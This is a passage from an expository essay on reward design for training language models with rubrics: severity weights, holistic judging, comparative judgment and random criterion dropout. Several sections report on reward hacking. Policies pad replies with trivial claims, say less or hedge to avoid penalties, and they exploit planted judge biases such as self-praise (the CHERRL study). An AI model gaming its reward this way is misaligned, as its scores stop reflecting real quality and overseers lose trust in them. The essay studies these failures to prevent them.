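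A second cutoff at 0.3, with half credit between the two, would expose this change, because the response that fell from 0.4 to 0.2 would lose its half credit. Cole proves that if the hidden scores follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), a second cutoff exposes every stretch of this kind. A Gaussian is determined by its mean and spread. Many combinations of the two give the same share of responses above one cutoff, but only one combination also matches the share above a second. Two cutoffs create three grades, and under this model a fourth grade would reveal no further stretches.

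Cole tested the result on a 4-billion-parameter policy trained with GRPO. A larger model judged seven criteria for each answer to problems from MATH, a mathematics test, and SciBench, a test of university-level science. Cole fitted the Gaussian model to these grades and then stretched each criterion by a factor of 1.5. None of the 14 stretches changed the yes-or-no verdicts. With three grades instead of two, a statistical test on 1,024 responses had at least a 96.5% chance of detecting each stretch, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. Real monitoring would do worse, because this test used the exact distributions before and after the stretch.

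Cole constructed these stretches deliberately, and four searches through responses from training found no exact blind case. The study's reference model treats ordinary improvement as a change in one general quality behind all the criteria. On HealthBench, it predicted the grades less accurately than the assumption that nothing had changed. Cole suggests that clinical tasks may be too varied for one general quality to describe progress on all of them.

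A three-grade scale also misses some harmful changes. If a policy learns a style that raises the score on every criterion in proportion to how strongly that criterion reflects general quality, the grades are the same as they would be after real improvement. Cole constructed two policies with identical grades whose predicted accuracy in mathematics differed by 18 percentage points, and even continuous scores would not distinguish them.

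The theorem is a good reason not to discard grades that a judge has already given. It supports the claim about harm less strongly, because the hidden score measures how well a response seems to meet a criterion. A judge might give half credit to a reply that recommends a tenfold overdose because it names the right drug and dosing interval.

### Captions with weighted errors

*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) uses severity weights to train a 32-billion-parameter model that describes images. A judge, Gemini 3 Pro, compares each caption with a reference caption, lists the differences and checks each one against the image. It puts errors of style in class 1, missing or incomplete details in class 2, and false claims in class 3. With D differences, the main version of the reward is

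$$R = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{E_A - E_B}{w_{\max} D}$$

where E is the total weight of the errors in the policy's caption (A) or the reference (B), and the fraction stays between −1 and 1. A caption whose errors weigh as much as the reference's earns 0.5. If there are ten differences and the weights are 1, 1.25 and 1.6, a caption with two false claims earns 0.43 against a reference with one error of style. With two errors of style instead, it would earn 0.47.

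The table shows how the weights affected captions of 160 test images.

| Weights for classes 1, 2 and 3 | False claims per caption | Missing facts per caption |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 2.18 | 0.49 |
| 1, 1.25, 1.6 | 1.60 | 0.76 |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1.32 | 0.92 |

Steeper weights made the model more cautious, with fewer false claims and more omissions. The difference between the last two rows is surprisingly large. Only the ratios between weights matter, because the formula divides by the largest weight, and an omission has 78% of the weight of a false claim in the second row and 75% in the third. The relative weight of style errors also fell, from 63% to 50%. With one result for each setting, some of the difference may be chance.

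Penalizing errors also gave the model a reason to be vague, since a caption that describes a car as "possibly red or orange" is hard to call false. The judge therefore counts vagueness as an error when the image is clear. The reward is also multiplied by

$$e^{-0.1 \times \text{excess hedges}}$$

where hedges are expressions such as "might be" or "some kind of", and a caption gets one free for every 90 words. A 180-word caption with five hedges has three too many and keeps 74% of its reward. This penalty cut the rate of hedging from 1.75 to 0.89 per 100 words, while false claims fell only slightly, from 1.60 to 1.52 per caption. The method also gives a neutral reward when the judge finds no differences, because full marks would favor captions that say very little.

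For comparison, *ClaimDiff-RL* trained the same model on a single rating from 0 to 10. The captions became much shorter and left out more facts. The average score on a public captioning test fell from 69.5 to 67.9 with a reference caption and to 65.8 without one. The weighted reward in the formula raised it to 71.5. This is good evidence for checking claims one by one, but we can learn little from it about severity weights, because the two methods differ in much more than the weights.

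The classes also depend on the type of error, not its size. The judge's instructions put any wrong count in class 3, whether the caption turns five chairs into six or fifty. *RadHiera* (Du, Yang and Li, 2025) uses a similar design for chest X-ray reports. It gives larger weights to critical conditions such as a collapsed lung, but a classifier first marks each condition only as present or absent. Missing a slight collapse therefore lowers the reward as much as missing a complete one. Removing this part of the reward lowered a measure of diagnostic accuracy from 0.394 to 0.368, but that change removed both the weights and the credit for correct diagnoses.

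### Penalties that make a model say less

*Baichuan-M3* (2026), a report on a medical model from the Chinese company Baichuan, describes what happens when a penalty depends only on how many claims are wrong. One program splits each reply into separate factual claims, and another searches medical sources and labels each claim as supported, refuted or uncertain. The usual approach adds a penalty to the rubric score:

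$$R = R_{\text{task}} - \alpha\,\frac{\text{unsupported claims}}{\text{all claims}}$$

The report identifies two ways to game this penalty. If a reply has 2 bad claims out of 20, a model can halve the penalty by adding 20 true but trivial ones. It can also avoid the penalty by saying less. In Baichuan's experiments, a fixed penalty of this kind reduced false claims but severely lowered the HealthBench score, which the report attributes to excessive caution.

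Baichuan changed the penalty in two ways. To prevent padding, the system merges claims that mean the same thing and weights each remaining claim by how closely it matches some sentence in the reply. The penalty is the weighted share of claims that are refuted or uncertain. To prevent excessive caution, the system applies the penalty only to replies that already do the task well:

$$R = R_{\text{task}} - \lambda \times \text{weighted share}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10\,(R_{\text{task}} - 0.85)/0.2}}$$

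The factor λ is below 0.01 for a reply with a task score of 0.75, 0.5 at 0.85, and above 0.99 at 0.95. The final model scored 65.1 on HealthBench, about one point below the 66.2 of a version trained without the penalty. That loss is worth accepting because the share of refuted claims fell by nearly half, from 4.68% to 2.45%. The share of uncertain claims also fell, from 3.64% to 2.07%.

But under this formula, doing the task better can lower the reward. If 20% of a reply's weighted claims are bad, a task score of 0.80 gives a reward of 0.78, while a task score of 0.90 gives 0.72. This can happen whenever the share of bad claims exceeds 8%, which is close to the average for the version trained without the penalty. Below a task score of 0.75, false claims barely reduce the reward, so a poor reply can also be dangerous with little further penalty.

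The weight doesn't measure harm either, since a claim that fills a whole sentence can count for more than a dose mentioned in passing. Each claim still gets one verdict, so slightly wrong and wildly wrong doses both count as refuted. To save time, the system also reuses verdicts for claims with similar meanings, and the report acknowledges that this can confuse claims with slightly different doses.

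*Baichuan-M3* has a separate rule for conversations, which multiplies the reward for each turn by a factor that depends on the violation. The factor is about 0.1 for repetition and 0.9 for stiff phrasing. If a turn contains several violations, only the harshest factor applies. This is a small-scale version of Stigler's problem, because stiff phrasing adds no penalty to a turn that already contains repetition.

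Grading errors by size would reduce excessive caution more directly. Suppose a reply earns 1 point for giving a dose, and the policy's doses are 10% off in 30% of cases and tenfold too high in 2%. With the fixed deduction, giving a dose earns an average of 1 − 0.32 × 4 = −0.28 points, so the policy should give none. With the graded deduction, it earns 1 − 0.30 × 0.17 − 0.02 × 4 = 0.87 points. Both rules deduct 4 points for a tenfold error, but the fixed rule also deducts 4 points for a harmless 10% error, which discourages useful answers.

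### Objections to grading

Skeptics reply that judges agree less about how serious an error is than about whether there is one. Two examiners may agree that a dose is wrong but disagree about whether the error is moderate or severe. Some indirect evidence suggests that this matters. In Cole's study, the judge's cutoffs drifted during training by more than chance would explain. In *ClaimDiff-RL*, human experts confirmed 87% of the judge's labels for false claims and missing facts, but the paper reports no such check of the severity classes.

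However, judges can disagree more often without making the score noisier. Suppose two judges disagree about 10% of responses at each cutoff. With a yes-or-no verdict, they differ by the criterion's full weight on 10% of responses. With three grades, they differ on 20% of responses but usually by only half the weight, so the average difference in points is the same and large differences are rarer. This assumes the judges apply both cutoffs equally well, which is unlikely if the instructions define the middle grade vaguely.

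A more fundamental objection is that severity classes are themselves flags with cutoffs. Translation assessors and safety inspectors also sort errors into classes such as minor and major, and every error within a class gets the same penalty. If "severe" begins at a fivefold overdose, a fiftyfold overdose is penalized no more than a fivefold one. Each cutoff can also draw effort toward cases just on the wrong side of it, as targets in hospitals and schools sometimes do.

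This objection is correct, but a simple repair is to include several flags for the same quantity. For example, a rubric could take off 1 point if a dose is more than 10% too high, another point if it is more than twice the correct dose, and 2 more if it is more than five times the correct dose. An overdose just past the first cutoff then loses 1 point, and a tenfold overdose loses 4. Adding cutoffs leaves less room for an error to become more harmful without a further penalty. The rubric is still a weighted sum of yes-or-no verdicts, and a program or a judge can check each one separately.

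A checklist with several criteria gives partial credit, but that credit reflects the size of an error only if several criteria measure the same quantity at different cutoffs. Separate criteria for the drug, the dose and the interval would still treat reply C and reply D alike.

The direct evidence for graded credit is also disappointing. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the version of ProRubric with graded credit did no better than the all-or-nothing version. But its grades measured how fully a response met the group's description, not how much harm an error could do. The appropriateness score consists of yes-or-no verdicts, so it would not change if a tenfold error shrank to a twofold one.

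*ConRub-Med* (2026) found a benefit from a different third grade, which separated wrong content from missing content and gave wrong content negative credit. Training with this grade produced an average score of 51.51 on medical tests, compared with 49.26 for yes-or-no scoring, and the shortest responses of the variants compared. The yes-or-no runs earned higher rewards in training, which suggests they gained points by mentioning more. These results support penalizing a false statement more than an omission, but the method still penalized large and small errors equally.

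The same grade can also cover different kinds of failure. The judge in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* gives half credit to an answer that is partially correct, incomplete or slightly wrong. A policy trained on that grade would get no signal about whether to add something or correct something.

### Isolating the effect of size

A fair test needs errors whose size a program can measure, and drug doses are a good choice. Researchers could train the same model on the same dosing questions with three rewards that differ only in the deduction for a wrong dose:

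- a fixed deduction for any dose more than 10% from the right one
- a deduction that grows with the size of the error
- the same graded deductions, assigned at random to the wrong doses

The average deduction for the untrained model's wrong doses should be the same in all three versions, since otherwise the test would partly compare heavier penalties with lighter ones. The random version is included because graded deductions also break ties between wrong answers, which could change training even if the grades carried no information.

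The researchers would mainly measure the distribution of dosing errors on drugs absent from training, especially the share of doses at least five times too high. They would also need to count replies that give no dose or a uselessly wide range, because a model can avoid large errors by not giving a specific dose. If the size of an error matters, the graded deduction should produce fewer large overdoses than either alternative, without more evasive replies. The benefit should be greatest for models that rarely find the right dose, since a fixed deduction scores nearly all their answers the same and so gives them little to learn from.

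## The view that work should be judged as a whole

Programs cannot measure how far an essay is from a good argument the way they can measure the size of a dosing error. For work like essays, some critics would abandon itemized scoring and ask a competent judge for one verdict on the whole piece.

### Sadler's case against fixed criteria

Sadler (2009) sets out this view for university coursework in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*. In *analytic* grading, a marker judges each criterion separately and a rule combines the results. In *holistic* grading, the marker forms an overall judgment first and gives reasons afterward. Sadler limits the argument to tasks with many possible good answers, such as essays, designs and clinical consultations. He excludes tasks whose criteria capture everything that matters, such as a problem-solving method assessed for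 correctness, efficiency and robustness.

Sadler reports that experienced markers sometimes find a piece brilliant although it is not outstanding on every criterion. They also find some work mediocre even though it does well on every criterion. Sadler argues that such mismatches would remain even if markers never made a mistake, partly because any list of criteria includes only some of what matters. Published lists for written work usually have 6 to 12 criteria, but Sadler once collected more than 50 from such lists, and that collection was still incomplete. Experts also recognize some qualities they cannot put into words.

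In Sadler's view, adding criteria doesn't solve the problem, because the value of one feature often depends on others. In the earlier example of the feverish toddler, advice about fluids is useful after an emergency referral, but without a referral it suggests that home care is enough. A weighted sum adds 2 points for the advice either way. A rubric author who foresees this can write a criterion for the combination, but six criteria form 15 pairs and 42 larger combinations, and a 30-item medical rubric has 435 pairs.

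The evidence for all this is thin. Sadler draws on conversations with academics and gives no counts, so we can't tell how often the mismatches occur. A mismatch also doesn't show which of the two grades is wrong. Sadler acknowledges that in some fields simple formulas have predicted outcomes as well as experts or better, but replies that grading has no independent outcome, such as a later scan result, to test a formula against. Holistic grades can't be tested that way either. Sadler accepts that traditional holistic marking is unreliable and asks for better forms of it.

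### Overall ratings in clinical exams

Clinical skills exams, in which every candidate works through the same series of stations, allow a partial test because researchers can check whether more experienced candidates score higher. An actor usually plays the patient from a script, and examiners use a checklist, a rating scale or both (Wood, 2011).

Regehr and colleagues (1998) tested 53 surgery residents on simulated operations, using bench models at eight 15-minute stations. Two surgeons marked each station. One completed a checklist and then an overall rating scale, while the other used only the rating scale. On a scale where 1 is perfect, consistency between stations was 0.79 for the checklists, 0.85 for ratings alone and 0.89 for ratings that followed a checklist.

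Regehr and colleagues found that checklist scores explained 58% of the variation in the residents' level of training, and that adding the same surgeon's ratings raised this to 71%. Surgeons may recognize senior residents and rate them generously, so that result alone would be weak evidence. But the pattern was much the same when the researchers used the scores to predict independent evaluations of the finished operations.

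In *OSCE Checklists Do Not Capture Increasing Levels of Expertise*, Hodges, Regehr and colleagues (1999) compared 14 medical students on clinical placements, 14 family medicine residents and 14 practicing family physicians. Each participant interviewed two simulated patients for 15 minutes. The physicians scored highest on overall ratings and lowest on yes-or-no checklists.

A likely explanation is that experienced physicians skip questions they judge unnecessary, while a checklist gives a point for every listed question. However, the three groups did not differ significantly in how accurately they diagnosed patients. The study therefore doesn't show that the physicians' interviews led to better decisions, and the examiners may have been rewarding a confident manner.

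*A systematic review of validity evidence for checklists versus global rating scales* (Ilgen, Ma and colleagues, 2015) combined results from 45 studies of simulation exams, with 1,819 trainees in total.

| Pooled reliability | Checklist | Overall rating scale |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between examiners | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Consistency between items | 0.66 | 0.92 |
| Consistency between stations | 0.69 | 0.80 |

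The top row weakens the main argument for checklists in exams, since examiners agreed almost as well without them. The other rows make the rating scales look somewhat better than they are. A halo effect would make items more consistent, because one strong impression would raise every rating. Most exams with several stations also used the same rating scale throughout but a new checklist at each one.

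Both methods usually distinguished experienced trainees from beginners about equally well. When they differed, the rating scale usually did better. The two scores correlated at 0.76, but in 39 of the 45 studies the same examiner filled in both, which may have made the scores more alike. Nearly all the studies tested technical skills such as surgery, so the results may not apply to interviews like those Hodges and colleagues examined.

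These studies compare overall with itemized judgment and graded with yes-or-no scoring at the same time, which neither side usually mentions. The overall rating scales in the review had an average of six items, each with more than two possible grades, while the checklists had an average of 19 yes-or-no items. The scales may therefore have done better because they record degrees, which would support critics of yes-or-no flags as much as those who favor judging work as a whole.

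### What candidates expect

All of these comparisons could be misleading if candidates prepare for one kind of score and receive another. McIlroy, Hodges and colleagues (2002) tested this by leading some medical students to expect checklists and others to expect overall ratings, so they could compare both kinds of score under each expectation.

This design can distinguish students trying harder from students adapting to the measure. If one group simply tried harder, both of its scores should rise. If students adapt, each group should do relatively better on the score it expects. McIlroy and colleagues concluded that students do adapt. Students who expect a checklist have a reason to ask many short questions quickly, since any of them might earn a point, while students who expect an overall rating have a reason to listen and follow up on the answers.

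This is more relevant to gaming than the reliability figures are, because it concerns how a score changes the performance it measures. It also slightly weakens the case for overall ratings, which may look trustworthy partly because candidates were aiming at a checklist. The ratings could become less trustworthy once everyone learns what impresses examiners.

### Choosing the better of two

*Comparative judgment* tries to keep whole judgment while making it more consistent. A marker sees two pieces of work and chooses the better one, without giving marks. After many such choices by many markers, a statistical model places every piece on a scale. The psychologist Louis Thurstone developed the idea in 1927. In a common modern version, if a and b are the positions of two pieces, then

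$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a-b)}}$$

Two pieces at the same position each win half the time. A piece one unit higher wins 73% of the time, and a piece two units higher wins 88%. Software finds the positions that make the markers' actual choices most probable. A harsh marker causes no problem, because the harshness applies equally to both pieces.

The usual measure of reliability is the share of the spread in positions that is not due to estimation error:

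$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\text{variance of positions} - \text{average error variance}}{\text{variance of positions}}$$

If the positions have a variance of 4 and the average error variance is 0.4, the reliability is 0.90. Pollitt (2012) reported 0.96 for a trial with schoolchildren's writing, which would be exceptional for essay marking.

Bramley (2015), at Cambridge Assessment, disputed such reliability figures because of how the software chose the pairs. To save time, an adaptive system mostly pairs pieces that seem close in quality. An average essay that wins its first comparisons by luck is then compared mostly with other early winners, and rarely with the average essays it would beat only half the time. The essays' estimated positions therefore stay too far apart, and the reliability formula counts the extra spread as real differences in quality. Bramley simulated judges who chose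 at random, which should give a reliability of about zero, and still got one well above that.

This is a strong objection to the highest figures but not to the method, which also works with randomly chosen pairs, though it needs many of them. Verhavert and colleagues (2019) analyzed 49 assessments and estimated that a reliability of 0.70 takes 10 to 14 comparisons per piece, while 0.90 takes 26 to 37. Each comparison covers two pieces, so marking 100 essays to a reliability of 0.90 would take 1,300 to 1,850 comparisons.

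Even a genuine 0.90 would show only that the markers agree. If they all prefer longer essays, the scale will reliably measure length. The reward models described earlier have the same weakness, since developers usually fit them with the same equation.

### Machine judges and expert writing

Some AI developers now propose having a language model judge a response as a whole. Meta AI's *Unified Post-Training via On-Policy-Trained Language Model as a Reward Model* describes a judge that reasons about a response and then gives a reward, without explicit scoring rules. The paper treats rubric scoring as a special case, because such a judge can apply criteria flexibly in its reasoning. The whole-list ratings in Gunjal and colleagues' tests and in the ProRubric controls are encouraging for this approach, but both still gave the judge a list of criteria.

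In September 2026, other Meta researchers reported a test of whether model judges recognize good expert writing. Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) describes the method. The researchers removed a section, such as the introduction, from a published computer science paper and had a model write a replacement. A model judge then compared the replacement with the original in both orders, in case it favored whichever came first. Replacements had to be within about 15% of the original's length.

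Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 each served as both writer and judge. The judges preferred the machine's version in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on which model wrote and which judged. When GPT-5.6 instead wrote a rubric for each task, the machine's version scored higher every time. According to Novaknown, the rubrics tended to penalize experts for deliberate omissions and to reward breadth and surface fluency.

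A policy trained on either the rubric or the direct comparison would learn to write less like the experts. Supporters of whole judgment can cite the rubric's worse result, but asking the judge for a single verdict would do little to prevent this drift away from expert writing.

The argument depends on the experts' sections being better. Published introductions vary in quality, and preferring machine writing is not an error if the machine wrote better. AI apparently does write better than experts in another kind of academic writing, peer review. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found AI-written reviews of papers better than those of well-paid experts on every measure they could construct. Dolan (2026), in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*, reports that former journal editors preferred the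 AI reviews in the large majority of cases, as did an AI judge.

King and Worthington summarize earlier comparisons of human and AI reviews, which had mixed results. For 119 articles at *BMJ Open*, human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. At a cardiology journal, two editors rated reviews of 40 manuscripts without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each review, and scored the AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria.

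Experts could settle the question for paper sections by comparing the originals with the replacements without knowing which is which. The 38 human judgments that Novaknown reports all compare a trained model's writing with the same model's writing before training, so they do not settle it. The study is therefore good evidence that model judges and published experts have different preferences, but weaker evidence that the judges are wrong.

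### Planting a bias in the judge

If a judge does have a mistaken preference, training can find it. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a test environment called CHERRL to watch this happen. They took the score from an ordinary model judge and added a bonus whenever a second judge detected a chosen feature:

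$$\text{reward} = \text{ordinary score} + 0.5 \times \text{feature (1 if present, 0 if not)}$$

The features were certain words, phrases of blessing, praise of the response itself, and a particular layout. Because the bonus was separate from the rest of the reward, the researchers could see whether the reward was rising through better work or through the bonus. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on medical questions and instruction-following tasks, planting one bias per run. Gaming appeared in six of the eight runs. They dated the start of gaming to the step when the bonus had clearly separated the two scores and the feature had become common in high-scoring responses.

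The table compares the start of gaming with an odds ratio from the first 60 steps. A ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in successful responses than in unsuccessful ones.

| Planted preference | Task | Odds ratio | Step when gaming began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blessings | medicine | 1.02 | 68 |
| Certain words | medicine | 0.91 | 91 |
| Certain words | instructions | 1.09 | 116 |
| Layout | instructions | 0.86 | 301 |
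| Self-praise | medicine | 0.57 | 460 |
| Self-praise | instructions | 0.53 | 478 |

The policy generally found a bias sooner when the favored feature already tended to accompany good answers, though six runs are too few to establish the pattern firmly. Wang and colleagues suggest that training then reinforces the feature along with the good work. This is a problem for judging work as a whole, because the features a careful judge is most likely to favor, such as thoroughness or polish, also tend to accompany good work.

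Once gaming began, it seemed to spread faster when the policy could produce the feature more easily. When asked directly, the untrained model used the chosen words every time but produced the layout in only 66% of attempts, and the layout bias spread most slowly. Raising the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0 hardly affected that speed.

A judge comparing whole responses sometimes missed the damage. On IFBench, a test of instruction following, the policy trained with the self-praise bonus scored 23.7, compared with 33.3 for one trained without a bonus. But on Arena-Hard, where a model chooses between whole responses, the policy trained with the bonus scored higher, at 10.5 compared with 8.5. In the medical runs, Arena-Hard scores did reflect the harm from self-praise, at 8.5 with the bonus and 10.6 without it.

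CHERRL does not show that an overall rating is easier to game than a checklist, because its ordinary judge used rubrics and the researchers added the bias deliberately. Mahmoud and colleagues found that a checklist judge can be biased too. But an overall rating is more open to bias, because the judge's instructions don't specify which features to ignore.

### Consistency and explanation

Whole judgment can take account of context, priorities and how the parts fit together, which a fixed list often misses, but it is more affected by the judge's state of mind. Sadler describes how a marker who has just read several excellent essays may undervalue an average one, how standards drift over a long session, and how knowing a student can affect the grade. Some of these errors also affect judgments of single criteria. Ilgen and colleagues found that expert examiners with a well-designed rating scale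 lose little consistency when they judge work as a whole. There is less reason to trust whole judgments by language models, because the plain ratings that Viswanathan and colleagues tested made a policy slightly worse.

Collecting new human feedback during training can limit the damage from over-optimization. Ye and Benton (2026) train a policy against a model judge, stop when the policy starts to over-optimize, collect new feedback from experts and update the judge before continuing. The experts write in ordinary language, so they can explain what is wrong without turning it into points. This method suits fields where experts can assess only a few responses, but it depends on stopping in time. Checking responses one at a time may not be enough to detect the problem. In CHERRL, monitors that looked at each training step separately missed the gaming in three of six runs. An AI agent that compared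 early and late responses found it in all six, and dated its start to within 16 steps in five of them.

The lack of explanation is harder to fix. A single grade doesn't show where the work fell short, and reasons written afterward may not be the ones that led to the grade. But itemized marks can mislead in the same way. Sadler reports that some markers decide the total first and then spread the points over the criteria, or adjust the points until the sum matches their overall impression. The student then receives a precise explanation of a decision that the marker made on other grounds. Sadler's remedy is for students to practice judging their classmates' work as a whole and writing down their reasons, so that they learn to recognize quality in their own drafts.

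Meta's repair for its judges combines the two approaches by using examples of expert work to correct the list, then training on the corrected list. The researchers repeatedly revised the instructions for writing rubrics until the experts' sections scored above the machine's. On papers held out from this process, the experts' sections went from trailing by an average of 4.2 points to leading by 2.76 over seven rounds. The researchers then trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on the new rubrics. In blind comparisons on their own papers, the researchers preferred its writing to the untrained model's by 16 to 2, and readers preferred its stories by 19 to 1.

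The result is still a readable list, but it draws on qualities that nobody had managed to list in advance. It also keeps the assumption that the expert's version is better, and the researchers acknowledge that the rubrics may still favor their own model. The method helped much less with Wikipedia articles, raising the score from 2.7 to 4.0 on a scale where human writing scores 10. Novaknown reports that Meta partly blames the limits of the model that judged the responses during training.

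## The view that a score should not be predictable

Meta's corrected rubrics are still fixed lists, so a policy earns points for the same things at every training step. Some critics think this repetition is the problem. *Rubric Dropout*, which Scale AI released in August 2026, gives the example of "well-organized", a generic criterion used in the rubrics for many prompts. If a policy starts opening every answer with a tidy bulleted summary and this satisfies the judge, training reinforces the summary at every later step and on every prompt with that criterion, whatever the rest of the answer contains. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) similarly describes reward hacking as overfitting to a single brittle version of the rubric.

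Supporters of this view propose keeping people or models uncertain about what will count. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) traces the idea to Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1830 that candidates for the civil service would study the whole field if they could not know which part the examiners would test. The paper also quotes Bevan and Hood, who in 2004 recommended more randomness in assessing England's health services and compared this to an unseen exam, for which "it is safest for students to cover the syllabus".

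### When to announce what a test covers

Secrecy can also reduce compliance. *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006) compares examiners with traffic police who can patrol only a few roads. If the police keep the locations secret, drivers face a small chance of a fine on every road. They slow down everywhere if that chance is enough to deter them, but otherwise they speed everywhere. In the second case, the police would do better to announce the patrols, which at least slows traffic on those roads.

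The same reasoning applies to a hypothetical course with ten topics and an exam that can cover only four. Knowing a tested topic is worth 5 to a student. If the examiner keeps the four topics secret, learning any one topic is worth 5 × 4/10 = 2 on average.

| Cost of learning one topic | Topics learned if the test is secret | Topics learned if the test is announced |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | 4 |
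| 6 | 0 | 0 |

Secrecy works only for the student who learns easily, so Lazear recommends announcing the exact requirements to students who find learning hard and giving more able students a vaguer standard. The best choice also depends on the cost of testing. If the exam covered seven topics, the average value of a topic would rise to 3.5, and the student who finds learning hard would then learn all ten without being told which ones would be tested.

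This argument for secrecy depends on the examiner being unable to test everything, but in rubric training a judge can check the full list for every response.

### When random weights balance effort

Ederer and colleagues show that uncertainty can help even when an employer measures everything. In their model, a worker has two tasks and finds one easier, but the employer doesn't know which. If both tasks pay the same published rate, the worker does only the easier one. Paying more for the harder task would fix this if every worker found the same task harder. But some find the first task harder and others the second, and Ederer and colleagues prove that no menu of published linear contracts can get both kinds of worker to do both tasks.

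Their alternative is to toss a coin between two pay formulas. One pays β per unit of the first task and kβ per unit of the second, where k is less than 1, and the other reverses the rates. The worker divides effort between the tasks without knowing which formula will apply. Someone who dislikes risk then does some of each as a kind of insurance. When the worker does both tasks, the gap in effort is

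$$e_{\text{easy}} - e_{\text{hard}} = \frac{1}{r\beta(1-k)}\,\ln\frac{\lambda-k}{1-k\lambda}$$

where λ is how many times as costly the harder task is and r measures the worker's dislike of risk. The table uses λ = 1.2, β = 1 and k = 0, so the coin decides which task gets paid at all.

| Dislike of risk (r) | Effort on the easier task | Effort on the harder task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
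| 4 | 0.23 | 0.19 |

A worker who is indifferent to risk ignores the coin toss and does only the easier task. Published rates are also better for the employer in any of these cases:

- The employer knows which task the worker finds easier, or the worker finds both equally easy.
- The worker's dislike of risk is too weak to produce any effort on the harder task.
- The employer's need for balanced work is no stronger than the worker's preference between the tasks.

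Outside these cases, random weights can be the worse choice, because the employer must pay the worker extra for bearing risk. They work best when the worker only slightly prefers one task to the other, the worker strongly dislikes risk, the employer badly needs effort balanced across the tasks, and measurement errors are small or affect both tasks alike. The result also assumes that pay rises in proportion to measured performance. A sufficiently complicated published formula could have the same effect more cheaply, although workers might not understand it.

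Rubric training seems to fail two of these conditions. A developer can measure how often the policy meets each criterion, and so knows which ones are easy. GRPO also mostly pushes the policy toward a higher average score, not a less variable one, so the policy resembles a worker who is indifferent to risk. On this theory, the developer should openly raise the weights of the hard criteria rather than randomize the scoring. If random scoring does help a language model, the benefit must come from some other mechanism.

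### Dropping criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* tests random scoring directly. At each training step, it removes a random share of each rubric's criteria from the reward but always keeps at least three. Write m = 1 for a criterion that stays and m = 0 for one that goes. The reward is then

$$\tilde{R} = \frac{\sum_k m_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k m_k w_k}$$

The judge still checks every criterion in a single call, so the method costs nothing extra, and evaluation always uses the full rubric.

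Within a step, all 16 responses to a prompt are graded with the same criteria dropped. GRPO learns by comparing these responses, and the comparison would mean little if one were graded on emergency referral and another only on advice about fluids. Dropping the same criteria also gives the whole group the same denominator, which cancels when GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

Before that division, dropping a share f of the criteria multiplies every response's average advantage by 1 − f, so the method must work by adding noise. Suppose one response leads its group by 10 points on a single criterion, and another leads by one point on each of ten criteria. If each criterion is dropped half the time, both leads average 5 points, but the first has a standard deviation of 5 and the second only 1.6. Noise slows learning, so the policy should be slower to pick up a trick that depends on one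 criterion than a broad improvement. *Rubric Dropout* offers this as an intuition, not an established explanation.

By the same intuition, dropout is risky for decisive criteria. In the toddler example, the referral is a single criterion with a large weight, so dropout makes its signal the noisiest. If a group contains only reply A, which refers the child to hospital, and reply B, which gives four pieces of minor advice, B always wins by 8 points to 5 when all six criteria are used. If training keeps three of the six at random, A wins in the half of steps that include the referral. That is an improvement, but the policy still learns to prefer B in the other half.

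If the referral criterion were never dropped, A would win every time, because B could earn at most 4 points from the other two criteria. *Rubric Dropout* mentions exempting essential criteria as an extension but doesn't test it. An exemption would not be enough on a longer list. With a referral and 29 minor items, B would still win by 28 points to 5 if the referral and 14 other items were kept.

### A slower decline

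Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters were trained on RubricHub's medical and science prompts, with GPT-4o-mini judging their responses. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, both scored each model on separate tests, HealthBench-Hard for medicine and ResearchQA for science. The stronger judge wasn't used for training because it cost about 20 times as much.

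Without dropout, the stronger judge's score for the 8B medical model peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. If the stronger judge had only been stricter by a constant amount, its scores would have been lower but would have kept rising with the training judge's.

The table gives the stronger judge's scores for the 8B models.

| Criteria dropped | Medicine, peak | Medicine, average over steps 400–600 | Science, peak | Science, average over steps 400–600 |
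|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropping about half the criteria raised the late-training score by 2.0 points in medicine and 7.0 in science. The science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak by step 600, compared with 21.5 points when no criteria were dropped. Dropping 60% of the criteria left the late-training medical score 0.5 points lower than dropping none.

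In medicine, the peak scores with and without dropout are nearly the same, which limits the benefit of dropout. A developer who could use the stronger judge could stop training near step 240 and keep a model that scores 31.2, better than the late average with dropout. Dropout is therefore most useful to developers who can't tell when to stop training.

In science, the benefits of dropout were on the more demanding criteria. At step 600, the stronger judge accepted 41.9% of the criteria about comparisons without dropout and 55.9% with half the criteria dropped. Late in training, responses from the policy trained without dropout were mostly repeated headers and placeholder lists, and in science they all reached the length limit.

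The medical gain is less certain than the science gain because nearly every setting had only one training run. The exception was the 4B medical model with half the criteria dropped, where one run averaged 26.2 late in training and a repeat averaged 23.1. The first figure is 3.0 points above the run without dropout, and the second is slightly below that run. Chance can evidently move these scores by more than the 2.0 points the 8B medical model gained. The 7.0-point gain in science is harder to attribute to chance, and dropout also helped the two smaller science models.

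### Near-duplicates

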